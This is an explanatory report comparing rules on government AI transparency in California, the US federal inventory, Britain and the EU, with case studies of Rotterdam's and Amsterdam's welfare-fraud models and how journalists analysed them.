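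It is also unclear how much the city would have to disclose about Google's data. The law refers in one place to data "used by the developer to train" the system and in another to datasets "used in the development" of it. Under the first phrase, San José would have to describe only its own 3,227 pairs, but under the second it might also have to describe the millions of pairs used to train Google's base model, which the city may know little about. The first reading seems more natural because that phrase sets the scope of the whole duty, but it leaves out nearly all the data.

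An early draft of the law would have required a separate description of each dataset, with sample values. The committee proposed a "high-level summary" instead, because competitors might combine the details and work out exactly what a company had trained on. The law allows San José to publish an equally brief summary, although the city has no competitor for handling pothole reports.

### Government models outside the law

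The law does not cover the benefits office's fraud model, which decides which claimants to investigate, because the model produces a score and not text or images. It would not cover a formula like Idaho's either. The April 2024 draft applied to all AI. Business groups asked legislators to narrow it to high-risk systems, but the final version is limited to generative systems instead. A chatbot that explains how to claim a benefit may therefore need a summary of its training data.

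Some generative systems are also exempt. One exemption covers systems whose sole purpose is "security and integrity". The term comes from California's consumer privacy law, where it includes resisting "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions". The benefits office could plausibly claim this exemption for a chatbot it offered claimants solely to check their documents for forgery. The other exemptions cover systems used only to operate aircraft, and defence or national-security systems made available only to a federal body.

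The law also excludes tools for staff, because it covers only systems for members of the public. The California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot* describes Poppy, a generative assistant that state employees built for state bodies. The early draft covered systems made "for use by a third party", which might have included a tool that one department built for others. Under the final wording, a caseworker could use such an assistant to draft a letter refusing benefits, and the claimant would have no right under this law to a summary of the assistant's training data.

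An agency may also offer the public a chatbot without training a model. California's forestry and fire department, Cal Fire, has a wildfire chatbot that got attention for its weak answers. According to International Fire and Safety Journal's *California's wildfire chatbot prompts fire protection concerns*, a company called Citibot created the chatbot, which draws its answers from two websites. If the software only looks up passages to answer questions, Cal Fire has not fine-tuned a model. Citibot might owe a summary as the developer, but it would post the summary on its own website, where few people worried about a fire would look.

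### Whether agencies comply, and who could make them

Web searches in early December 2026 found no summary that a California agency had posted under the law. The searches were not exhaustive and could have missed a summary with an unexpected title. Many agencies may also have no tool that the law covers. A thorough check would be hard because the law does not require developers to tell anyone that they have posted a summary, or to add it to a central register.

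The law specifies neither a penalty nor an enforcer, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes. The Assembly committee expected enforcement through the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful business practices. The governor's 2025 budget proposed one Justice Department position and $340,000 for AB 2013, paid from a fund that collects penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2025).

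Suits under California's Unfair Competition Law are unlikely to work against agencies, though they may work against companies. California appeal courts have held that public bodies are not "persons" subject to suit under that law, for example in *California Medical Association v. Regents of the University of California* (2000). The attorney general, who would bring the state's cases, also runs the department that defends state agencies in court.

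A resident would probably do better to ask a court for a writ of mandate, an order that makes a public body carry out a clear legal duty. California courts sometimes allow any citizen to seek one when the duty is owed to the public. An agency that had posted nothing would have little defense, but one that had posted three vague sentences could argue that the law gives it discretion over the level of detail.

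### xAI's objections

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general three days before the law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement against it while the case continued.

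The trade-secret argument relies on the Constitution's ban on taking private property without compensation. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. In 2002 another federal appeals court used this reasoning to strike down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarettes. xAI argues that its choice of data is valuable because rivals do not know it, and that even a partial account of its sources could tell them what to collect. California's lawyers reply that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

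The strength of the argument depends on how much detail "sources or owners" requires. If a company found that an obscure archive of engineering manuals made its model much better, naming the archive would reveal the discovery, but listing "licensed technical documents" would not. xAI's summary lists broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. If that is enough to comply, xAI has lost little, and the summary would barely help an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing.

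xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which the state would need a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal chose a less demanding test, reasoning that the summaries are probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. Under that test, a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

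xAI had claimed that the state was targeting training data in order to influence the views the company's models express. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this, and added that consumers were entitled to consider perceived political bias when choosing a model. The judge also rejected, for now, xAI's argument that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, since the company had used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

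Bernal denied the injunction but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, perhaps by showing that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. Requiring less detail in the summaries makes it easier for California to answer the trade-secret objection, but harder to show that anyone benefits from reading them.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and that the district court had paused its own proceedings. In the meantime the duty to publish remains in force.

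### Whether an agency could make the same arguments

San José could not raise constitutional objections like xAI's against California. The Supreme Court held in *Trenton v. New Jersey* (1923) that a city cannot use the Constitution's protection of property against the state that created it. The First Amendment likewise protects private speakers from the government and does not stop a state from telling its own departments what to publish. California could require agencies to post test scores or sample data without showing, as it must for xAI, that the rule goes no further than necessary.

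A supplier could still object that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, as suppliers do under the federal records law. Google, for example, could object if San José had to describe Google's base data. The city could avoid most of that dispute by describing only the phrases it provided.

A victory for xAI would not directly excuse the city either, because the company is challenging the law only as it applies to itself. But legal experts worry that a broad ruling might undermine disclosure laws across the country, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

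The consumer-choice argument that persuaded Judge Bernal fits public services poorly. Someone who dislikes Grok's training data can use another chatbot, but a San José resident who dislikes the city's translator cannot use another city's service to report a local pothole. The resident can complain to the council, but would need to know about the Vietnamese scores, which the law does not require the city to publish.

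## Public registers of government AI in the United States, Britain and the European Union

The US federal government and Britain keep lists of the AI that public bodies use, and the EU has legislated for one. California has no central list, so a resident who wants to know what data trained an agency's chatbot must first find the agency's own page. A past claimant who looked up the benefits office's fraud model would learn something different from each of the three registers about the 10,000 case files used to train it.

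### What the US inventory covers

In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. Congress wrote this duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act in 2022. The current policy is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, OMB, that officials call M-25-21. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the questions that agencies must answer.

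US federal agencies must list AI uses at every stage from development to retirement, whether their own staff or a supplier built the system. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file nothing. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to produce a tool for the agency or already influences decisions about people.

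OMB also considers it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf software. Agencies instead state in a separate file whether they use AI for any of 20 common tasks, such as summarising a long report. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) report in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* that 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in that file. The agencies did not have to disclose anything about its data.

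An agency may withhold a use from the public version on the grounds that FOIA allows. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest, and it may not withhold anything to avoid embarrassment. An unofficial tally, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 24 withheld entries among the 3,611, but it would miss any use that an agency removed altogether. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that a search for "enforcement" in the IRS's 61 entries found nothing. The IRS has used scores to select tax returns for audit for decades, and GAO found that more than half of the agency's active AI uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

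### The questions about data

Which questions an agency must answer depends on how far along the use is and how risky. Five of them bear on training data or privacy:

- a description, in the agency's own words, of "any data used to train, fine-tune, and/or evaluate" the model
- whether the use involves personal information that the agency maintains
- which demographic variables, such as age or sex, the model uses
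- a link to the Federal Data Catalog, if the law requires the agency to publish the dataset
- a link to the privacy impact assessment, if there is a public one

The description is broader than in 2024, when agencies had to cover only data they owned. They must now also give an answer for a model that a supplier trained on its own data. But OMB dropped a 2024 question about whether the agency had documents showing that the training data suited its purpose. It also stopped asking whether the agency's senior privacy official had assessed the risks, and now asks for a link to an assessment instead. If that link is missing, a reader can't tell whether the agency skipped the assessment or didn't publish it.

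The benefits office could answer the first question with "closed case files, 2015 to 2022" without mentioning the two districts, the missing paper files or the investigators whose findings became the labels. No question covers the values that raters reward in a language model, which OMB deals with separately in memorandum M-26-04.

### How often agencies answer

Das and colleagues matched 1,332 uses that appear in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies had to describe the data for 548 of them in both years. By the study's counts, at least 340 of the 548 (62%) had an explicit answer in 2024 and at least 434 (79%) in 2025. Both figures could be somewhat higher, because the study sets aside 60 changes that involved answers such as "unknown" or "not applicable". The rate for all 3,611 uses may differ, since these 548 stayed in the inventory for two years.

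Much of the overall improvement came from the Justice Department, which supplied 105 of the 140 descriptions that were new in 2025. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 34 of the 46 that disappeared. Of 485 uses, 102 gained an answer about personal information and 90 lost one, so the response rate rose only from 78% to 81%. The VA had answered for nearly all its uses in 2024 but left the answer blank for all 159 in 2025.

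The study counted any answer as present, regardless of its content, and many answers contained little information. Among all entries that had to answer, the share that left the question about demographic variables blank fell from 58% to 35%, but the number that named a variable also fell, from 65 to 36. Other entries gave assurances such as "in compliance with all federal laws and agency regulations".

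The VA's entry for its Care Assessment Needs score, which estimates patients' risk of hospitalisation or death, was less complete in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 the department wrote that the data included medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, use of health care, social history and vital signs. It also listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as variables in the model. In 2025 it left the data description, the demographic variables and the question about personal information blank. Das and colleagues found no sign that the system itself had changed.

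Even the good entry stated that the score involved no personal information, which is hard to reconcile with a model that uses patients' laboratory results. A veteran who read only that answer would have been misinformed, but anyone counting completed fields would have recorded it as a success.

Readers who want to follow one system over time also have to match its entries across years themselves. OMB lets agencies remove the identification numbers from their public files, and 704 entries in the 2025 file have none. Das and colleagues had to match names and descriptions by computer, then check 186 doubtful pairs from 2024 and 2025 by hand. They describe other researchers who had similar trouble linking the inventory to system of records notices. A claimant who found the fraud model in the inventory might not be able to tell which notice covered the files.

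### Impact assessments and appeals

Agencies must answer further questions about high-impact AI that is already in use, including whether they have assessed its impact, obtained an independent review and set up an appeal process. These answers are more useful to people harmed by a model than to people whose files helped train it.

Published estimates of the missing answers vary widely because they measure different things. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked at least one required answer. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* reports that about 71% of the answers on each safeguard are blank, but that is a share of all 445 high-impact uses, including those still in development, for which agencies did not yet have to answer. Das and colleagues counted only deployed uses and looked only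 at the question on potential impacts. They found 102 blanks (45%), 94 of them from the VA. The unofficial tally found only 16 uses with an established appeal process.

An agency can avoid these questions by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Of 272 matched uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies did not have to explain 28 of these changes, and they gave no reason for 18 of the 28. Where OMB required a reason, the Justice Department pasted the same sentence into all 32 of its entries, stating that the output was not a "principal basis" for a significant decision.

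Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether a use meets that test, since officials usually combine a model's output with other information (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Agencies disagree even about the same tool. The Bureau of Prisons did not classify PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but another office in the Justice Department did. The benefits office could argue that its fraud score is not a principal basis for any decision because an investigator always makes the final one.

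An agency's answer about appeals can also change without explanation. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security reported an established way to contest its Hurricane Score, which officials used to help decide how closely to supervise people in immigration proceedings. In 2025 it reported that the law did not allow an appeal. The department retired the tool in July 2026.

According to Das and colleagues, a 2023 Stanford study by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho concluded that roughly half or more of federal agencies had not published an AI inventory. In December 2023, GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. By 2025, 41 agencies were reporting, so the main problem now is missing or empty answers within the inventories. GAO's 2026 audit of the IRS, for example, found entries without required information.

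### Britain's recording standard

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing one tool at a time, and the government publishes the completed records on its website. The standard is mandatory for central government departments and for other national bodies that serve or routinely deal with the public, according to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Local councils and police forces may take part. Police forces had submitted two records when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* to a records request appeared.

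In Britain, a department must publish a record if a tool deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on decisions that affect people. That includes tools that only score or sort cases. The fraud model would therefore need a full record, even if an American agency could argue that it was not high-impact. The duty begins at the pilot stage, when training is usually over, so the record comes too late for someone who wants to keep their file out of the first version's training data.

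The British template covers data in much more detail than the American form. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the UK government's guidance for the version used before a May 2025 revision, lists eleven fields for the data behind each model: the dataset's name, format, content, size, sensitive attributes, completeness and representativeness, web address, collection, cleaning, sharing agreements and storage. Sensitive attributes include proxies, such as a birthplace that may reveal someone's race. A separate field records whether developers used each dataset for training, validation or testing.

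The guidance gives an example of a full entry, for a fictional council that allocates school places. The data covers about 3,000 applicants a year, with about 40 attributes for each, including name, address, religion and disability. The council collected the original data from schools and pupils who had enrolled the year before. Its supplier removed duplicates and corrected spelling, and had access to the records for only three months. The council keeps them in identifiable form for four years.

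A parent would learn a lot from such a record, but it describes the data as representative "by definition" because the data include every applicant. The benefits office could make a similar claim if it trained on every closed case, even though its labels would still be wrong. None of the eleven fields specifically covers labels.

A UK register entry can also comply while giving little detail. The UK government bases its exemptions on freedom-of-information law, so a department need not publish what it could refuse to a requester. In the policy's sample entry, the field on dataset purposes contains only the words "EXEMPT: National security". A longer sample gives the reason that the details might help someone evade the tool. More often, the government expects departments to describe the type of data broadly and leave out the individual sources.

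*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared registers from around the world and found nearly every available field filled in Britain's 133 records. The US inventory had the broadest set of questions in the comparison and the lowest average completion, 55%. However, a vague British answer counts as complete, and a department that has written no records does not lower the British average.

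### How many British tools have a record

The government launched the standard in November 2021 and made it compulsory for departments in February 2024. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in its March 2025 report, *Use of AI in Government*, that the website held only 33 records as of that January, and warned that slow progress was putting public trust at risk. The government promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by that March.

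It met that deadline, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The article put the total at 125 records in April 2026, and Das and Guha found 133 in early summer. The highest count is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, but that count is undated.

These figures don't show how many records are missing. The promise covered only departments themselves and only tools they had already found. Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government technology projects, gives some idea of the gap. It has 135 British AI entries, and Das and Guha could match only six of them to official records. Different names probably hid some matches, and the European list includes pilots and local projects that do not need a record. Even so, a reader who relied on either list alone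 would miss many projects.

The standard does not apply to bodies outside Britain's Freedom of Information Act. These include the intelligence agencies, which use AI with few guardrails, according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (November 2026).

### The EU's database for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires far more work on training data than the American or British rules do, but most of the results go to regulators instead of the public.

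The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, among them deciding who gets public benefits and whether to reduce or reclaim them. The list probably covers the fraud model. It may not cover an audit model like the IRS's, because the preamble keeps tax authorities' administrative work out of the law-enforcement category. A developer that decides a listed system is not high-risk must still register it. The European Commission proposed dropping that requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it.

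Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to keep track of where training data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. They must look for gaps and for biases likely to harm people's rights, especially where a system's output shapes its future training data. The benefits office has this problem because it sends investigators to the North and then trains its system on what they find there. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

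Developers must describe their datasets in a technical file, including where the data came from and how they selected and labelled it. Regulators can demand the file, but the public cannot see it in the database.

The developer's public entry contains a "basic and concise description" of the information the system uses and how it works. The benefits office could read this as covering only the data entered into the finished model, such as a new claimant's income and household. A reader might learn more from the instructions for use, which the developer must also upload. These should include relevant information about the training data "when appropriate", which gives the developer considerable discretion.

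A public authority that uses the system must register too, so an office that built its own model would register twice, as developer and as user. As user, it must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. It has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, the risks to them, who will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. It sends the results to a regulator and publishes summaries of them and of any data protection assessment. The rights assessment concerns people on whom the office will use the model, so it does not clearly cover a past claimant whose file was used to train it but who no longer claims benefits.

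| What a past claimant might ask | US inventory | British standard | EU database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records trained the model? | One answer in the agency's own words | Name, content and size of each dataset | Perhaps a passage in the instructions for use |
| How did the office collect and clean them? | Only if it volunteers this | Separate fields for each | In the file for regulators |
| Who is missing from them? | No question | Completeness and representativeness | In the file for regulators |
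| Who decided what counted as fraud? | No question | No specific field | In the file for regulators, under labelling |
| Are they personal? | A yes-or-no question | A list of sensitive attributes | Summary of the data protection assessment, if there is one |

Buyers of general-purpose language models may find more about the training data in developers' summaries than in the registers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. An office that fine-tunes one of these models on its decision letters would rarely need to publish its own summary, because the Commission generally treats a modifier as a new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

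### Police and migration systems

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register their high-risk systems in a section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can open. These shorter entries list the developer, the user, the system and its purpose, but omit the description of the data and how the system works, the instructions for use, and the summaries of the rights and data protection assessments. Even a regulator with access would therefore have to request the technical file to learn about the training data.

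A traveller whose photograph helped train a border system would find no entry for it in the EU's public register, because EU lawmakers chose to hide the whole category, even when a particular system is harmless. The British standard is more flexible, since a department can publish most of a record and mark one field as exempt.

### The new dates

Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments that year, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, policing and migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay covers the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Registration depends on that classification, so agencies have no duty to register such systems until then.

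Older systems have longer to comply. If the benefits office starts using its fraud model in early 2027 and does not significantly redesign it, its deadline is 2 August 2030. By then some of the case files would be 15 years old, and many of the people in them would have stopped claiming benefits long before.

### Deadlines and penalties

The number of British records rose quickly once departments had a deadline. The website gained 33 records in its first 38 months, fewer than one a month. It gained another 92 over the next 15 months, about six a month, and then eight more in roughly three months. Making the standard mandatory had achieved much less on its own, since only 33 records existed almost a year later. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for getting departments to adopt it, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement at a meeting did not guarantee that teams would send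 in their records straight away.

British departments risk little by publishing their records late. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) rests on government policy, not statute, and no regulator reviews the records, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026). The strongest incentive is financial, because departments seeking spending approval for certain large or risky technology projects must explain how they will publish a record. But answering "no" will not lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

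The American rules penalize agencies that fail to apply required safeguards, but not those that leave the data description blank. Agencies had until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into line with OMB's minimum safeguards or stop using them. Several revised their inventories around that time, according to FedScoop. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label. Das and colleagues report that the VA completed its answers on risk for most uses and moved the rest into categories that did not require those answers. An agency that classifies its own systems can thus respond to a penalty either by giving better answers or by reclassifying systems so that it has fewer questions to answer.

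The EU has the strongest formal sanction of the three. A public authority may not use a high-risk system that its developer has failed to register, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a regulator. Each member state decides whether its authorities can be fined. But little detail about training data is required in the public entry, so an office could register on time, face no penalty and still leave a past claimant knowing no more about that data than before.

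### What officials say about cost and security

The UK government says a record takes three to five hours to write once a team has the information. At five hours each, all 136 records would have taken 680 hours, or 17 weeks of one person's time. Gathering the information and getting approval from lawyers, press officers and senior managers surely takes longer. That work is hardest when a supplier holds the details, and the government advises departments to tell suppliers, before signing a contract, what they will have to disclose.

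Officials take the security argument more seriously. The British guidance warns that too much detail about a fraud model's data could help people avoid detection, and recommends giving less detail on the design and datasets while still explaining how staff use the tool. It gives less weight to fears of hacking. It calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence" and suggests that if an ordinary record puts a tool at risk, the tool probably has weaknesses that need fixing anyway.

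Under that advice, the benefits office could still publish a useful entry on the fraud model. It could disclose that it trained the model on 10,000 closed cases, half from each district, and that investigators had opened four times as many in the North. It could withhold the weights and the score that triggers an investigation. The entry would give honest claimants in the North grounds to complain without helping dishonest ones much.

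## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model and the data released to journalists

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Journalists later obtained its source code and the finished model, and the city mistakenly released most of the training data to them. They learned far more about the model than they could have from the American, British or EU registers.

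### How the city scored people

Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED, reports that the consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model and the city took over its development in 2018. The city ranked recipients by score and usually investigated the top 1,000 to 1,500. Some only had to show bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* found that the city had investigated thousands of high scorers since 2018 and ended the benefits of hundreds.

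The model was a gradient boosting machine with 500 decision trees. Each tree is a series of up to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and each route through it ends in a number. Software fits the trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, it adds up their 500 numbers and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Within a tree, one answer determines the next question, so speaking poor Dutch might add a lot to a man's score and very little to a woman's. The benefits office's simple model can't make that distinction because it gives each field one fixed weight.

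The city used 315 variables, including age, the length of a person's last relationship and whether they played sports. Fifty-four of them came from caseworkers' opinions. The software turned any comment in one field into a 1 and a blank into a 0, so "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a comment saying the opposite. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that their notes were used in a fraud model.

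The training set described 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud" based on the result. The "yes fraud" label covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes on a form. The city had picked some of these people at random, some after anonymous tips and others in themed checks, for instance of all the men in one postcode. About half were labelled "yes fraud", but *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) reports that random checks found violations among about 21% of recipients.

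### How the journalists got the files

Lighthouse Reports and its partners sent more than 100 records requests in at least eight countries. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Some agencies elsewhere released documents without code, or code without documents. They commonly argued, like the IRS, that disclosure would help people cheat. In Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the journalists answer that most of the variables were traits people can hardly change, such as age. This answer is convincing for age, the most influential variable, but less so for how often someone emails the city.

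Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of variables, its performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists, but not the model file, which was needed to calculate scores. During a year of negotiations, the city offered to create artificial training data, and later to let the journalists run tests on an offline city computer, but it withdrew both offers. In September 2022, an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal, and its chairwoman asked whether the city could send the model as a PDF. Days later, the city agreed to hand over the model file.

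The city still refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead it sent a web page of charts showing the distribution of each variable. The page's source code contained the individual rows used to draw the charts, and anyone who opened it could read them. The rows had no names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam confirmed the mistake, reported it to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data. They kept it for their analysis, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law, and promised to delete it after publication.

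Even without names in the data, someone who knew a neighbour's age, languages, number of children and length of residence might well have found that neighbour's row and read about their debts or mental health. The city therefore had a serious reason to refuse to release the data, although it later leaked the data itself.

### Changing one trait at a time

Braun and colleagues tested the model in two ways. They first compared groups of real people in the training data, such as parents and non-parents, though any gap between the groups might come from other traits that parents tend to share. They then made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, left everything else unchanged, and scored both. In each test, a person counted as flagged if they scored above the cut-off for the top 10% of the training data.

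| Trait | Comparing real people | Changing only this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Poor Dutch on every measure | Not reported | 2.22 times as likely |
| Parent | 1.7 times their expected share of those flagged | 1.09 times, with one child |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Almost 0.02 higher, and 1.25 times as likely to be flagged |
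| Young | Higher scores | Average score rises from 0.45 to as much as 0.559 |
| Financial problems | More than twice as likely | Not reported |

Most of the gap for parents disappeared in the second test, so it came largely from other traits, such as having been in a relationship. The gap between women and men grew, because women's other traits had been lowering their scores and hiding part of the effect of sex.

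Traits also added up. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th out of 30,000, and those above about 27,000 risked investigation. The journalists turned him step by step into "Sara", an imaginary woman with two children who has left a long relationship and cannot pay her bills:

$$16{,}815 + 4{,}542 + 2{,}134 + 3{,}267 + 1{,}959 = 28{,}717$$

An imaginary Arabic-speaking migrant, "Yusef", reached a rank of 28,746. The city disclosed only the average and spread of its real scores, so the journalists had to simulate the full list to estimate these ranks. When they gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man.

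Changing one trait can produce profiles that match almost no one, such as a 65-year-old with a toddler. The team repeated its tests on artificial data and mostly got similar results. A bigger problem is that the tests show whom the model flagged but not whether those people broke the rules more often than others. If young people did break the rules more often, an accurate model would flag more of them. The journalists needed the labels to check this, but Rotterdam would not release them. Even if such differences exist, they might not justify using the language variables. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people for scrutiny by language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

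The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If random checks find violations in 21 out of 100 cases, the model would find them in about 32, and roughly two in three investigations would still have found nothing. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed another of the city's performance charts, called the model "essentially random guessing", though a 50% improvement would be better than that.

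### What the training data added to the code

The source code of a trained model contains few of the rules that decide a person's score. Rotterdam's code listed the variables and specified how to fit the decision trees, but the trees' questions and cut-offs were in the model file. The code also showed that the city had written a script to test whether the model flagged some groups too often. The city said it never ran that script, though it ran similar tests.

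Only the training data could show how few young people the model was trained on. It contained 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. If half of those 52 had broken the rules, the margin of error on that share would be about 14 percentage points, even if the city had picked them at random. Scores for people under 27 were therefore unreliable. But the shortage can't explain the whole effect of age, since scores also fell with each decade of age among older people.

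The data also contained a field for each person's language, with codes for 265 languages. Half the people had the code 0. Rotterdam did not know what this code meant, yet people who had it were over-represented among those flagged.

The city could have revealed both problems without exposing anyone. A chart of ages, which it was willing to send, would probably have shown the shortage of young people, and the city could have admitted in a data card that nobody understood the code. The leaked rows were most useful for making the tests realistic.

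Even with the training data, the journalists could not find out how the city had chosen each person for investigation. If the city checked men mostly at random and women mostly after accurate tips, the labels would be as skewed as the benefits office's, and the model would score women higher even if both sexes broke the rules equally often. The code and 12,707 rows of personal details would not expose this problem if no column recorded how each person was chosen. A small table showing how many men and women came from random checks, tips and themed checks would.

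### Rotterdam's reply

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, more than a year before the journalists published their test results. The journalists therefore cannot have forced the suspension, although a later article credits them with it. According to the Pulitzer Center, government-backed auditors had found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city had changed its selection of variables four times without removing the bias.

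Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, accepted the findings and said the city wanted "to be able to learn from the insights of others". The city now considers the Dutch-language variables an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It was developing a replacement but declined to share the details. The full public account of the model came too late to spare anyone an investigation. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) points out that it appeared six years after the model's launch.

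### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam had begun designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 to screen new welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators. When the journalists asked for the files in early 2023, the city complied immediately, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Smart Check used 15 variables, excluding sex, nationality and age, and a type of model that lets people inspect each variable's effect. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

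Amsterdam would not release individual applicants' records, but it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them the totals for each group, including how often the model had been right. Rotterdam had withheld this kind of outcome data. The journalists had to trust Amsterdam's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but this arrangement seems much better than waiting for a leak.

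The totals for the first version show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Share wrongly or rightly flagged | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who had done nothing wrong | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

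By the last measure the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and by the others on non-Dutch ones. No adjustment could have fixed everything. Let $p$ be the share of a group whose applications deserve investigation, $c$ the share of those that the model catches, and $d$ the share of its flags that are wrong. The chance of a wrong flag for someone who has done nothing wrong is then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{d}{1-d} \times c$$

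If $p$ differs between two groups but $c$ and $d$ are the same for both, their chances of a wrong flag must differ. The table implies that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. But those figures depend on officials' judgements, and the city admitted that its labelling was subjective.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure in the table, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and did so by reweighting the training data. Suppose investigators found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western applicants' files and 40 of 100 Western applicants' files. If each non-Western file with problems counts as 0.83 of a file and each one without counts as 1.25, files with problems make up half of that group's weighted total. Swapping the two weights for the Western files also brings that group to half. The weighted data then contain no link between nationality and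 problems for the model to learn. The method works the same way whether the original gap was real or came from biased investigators.

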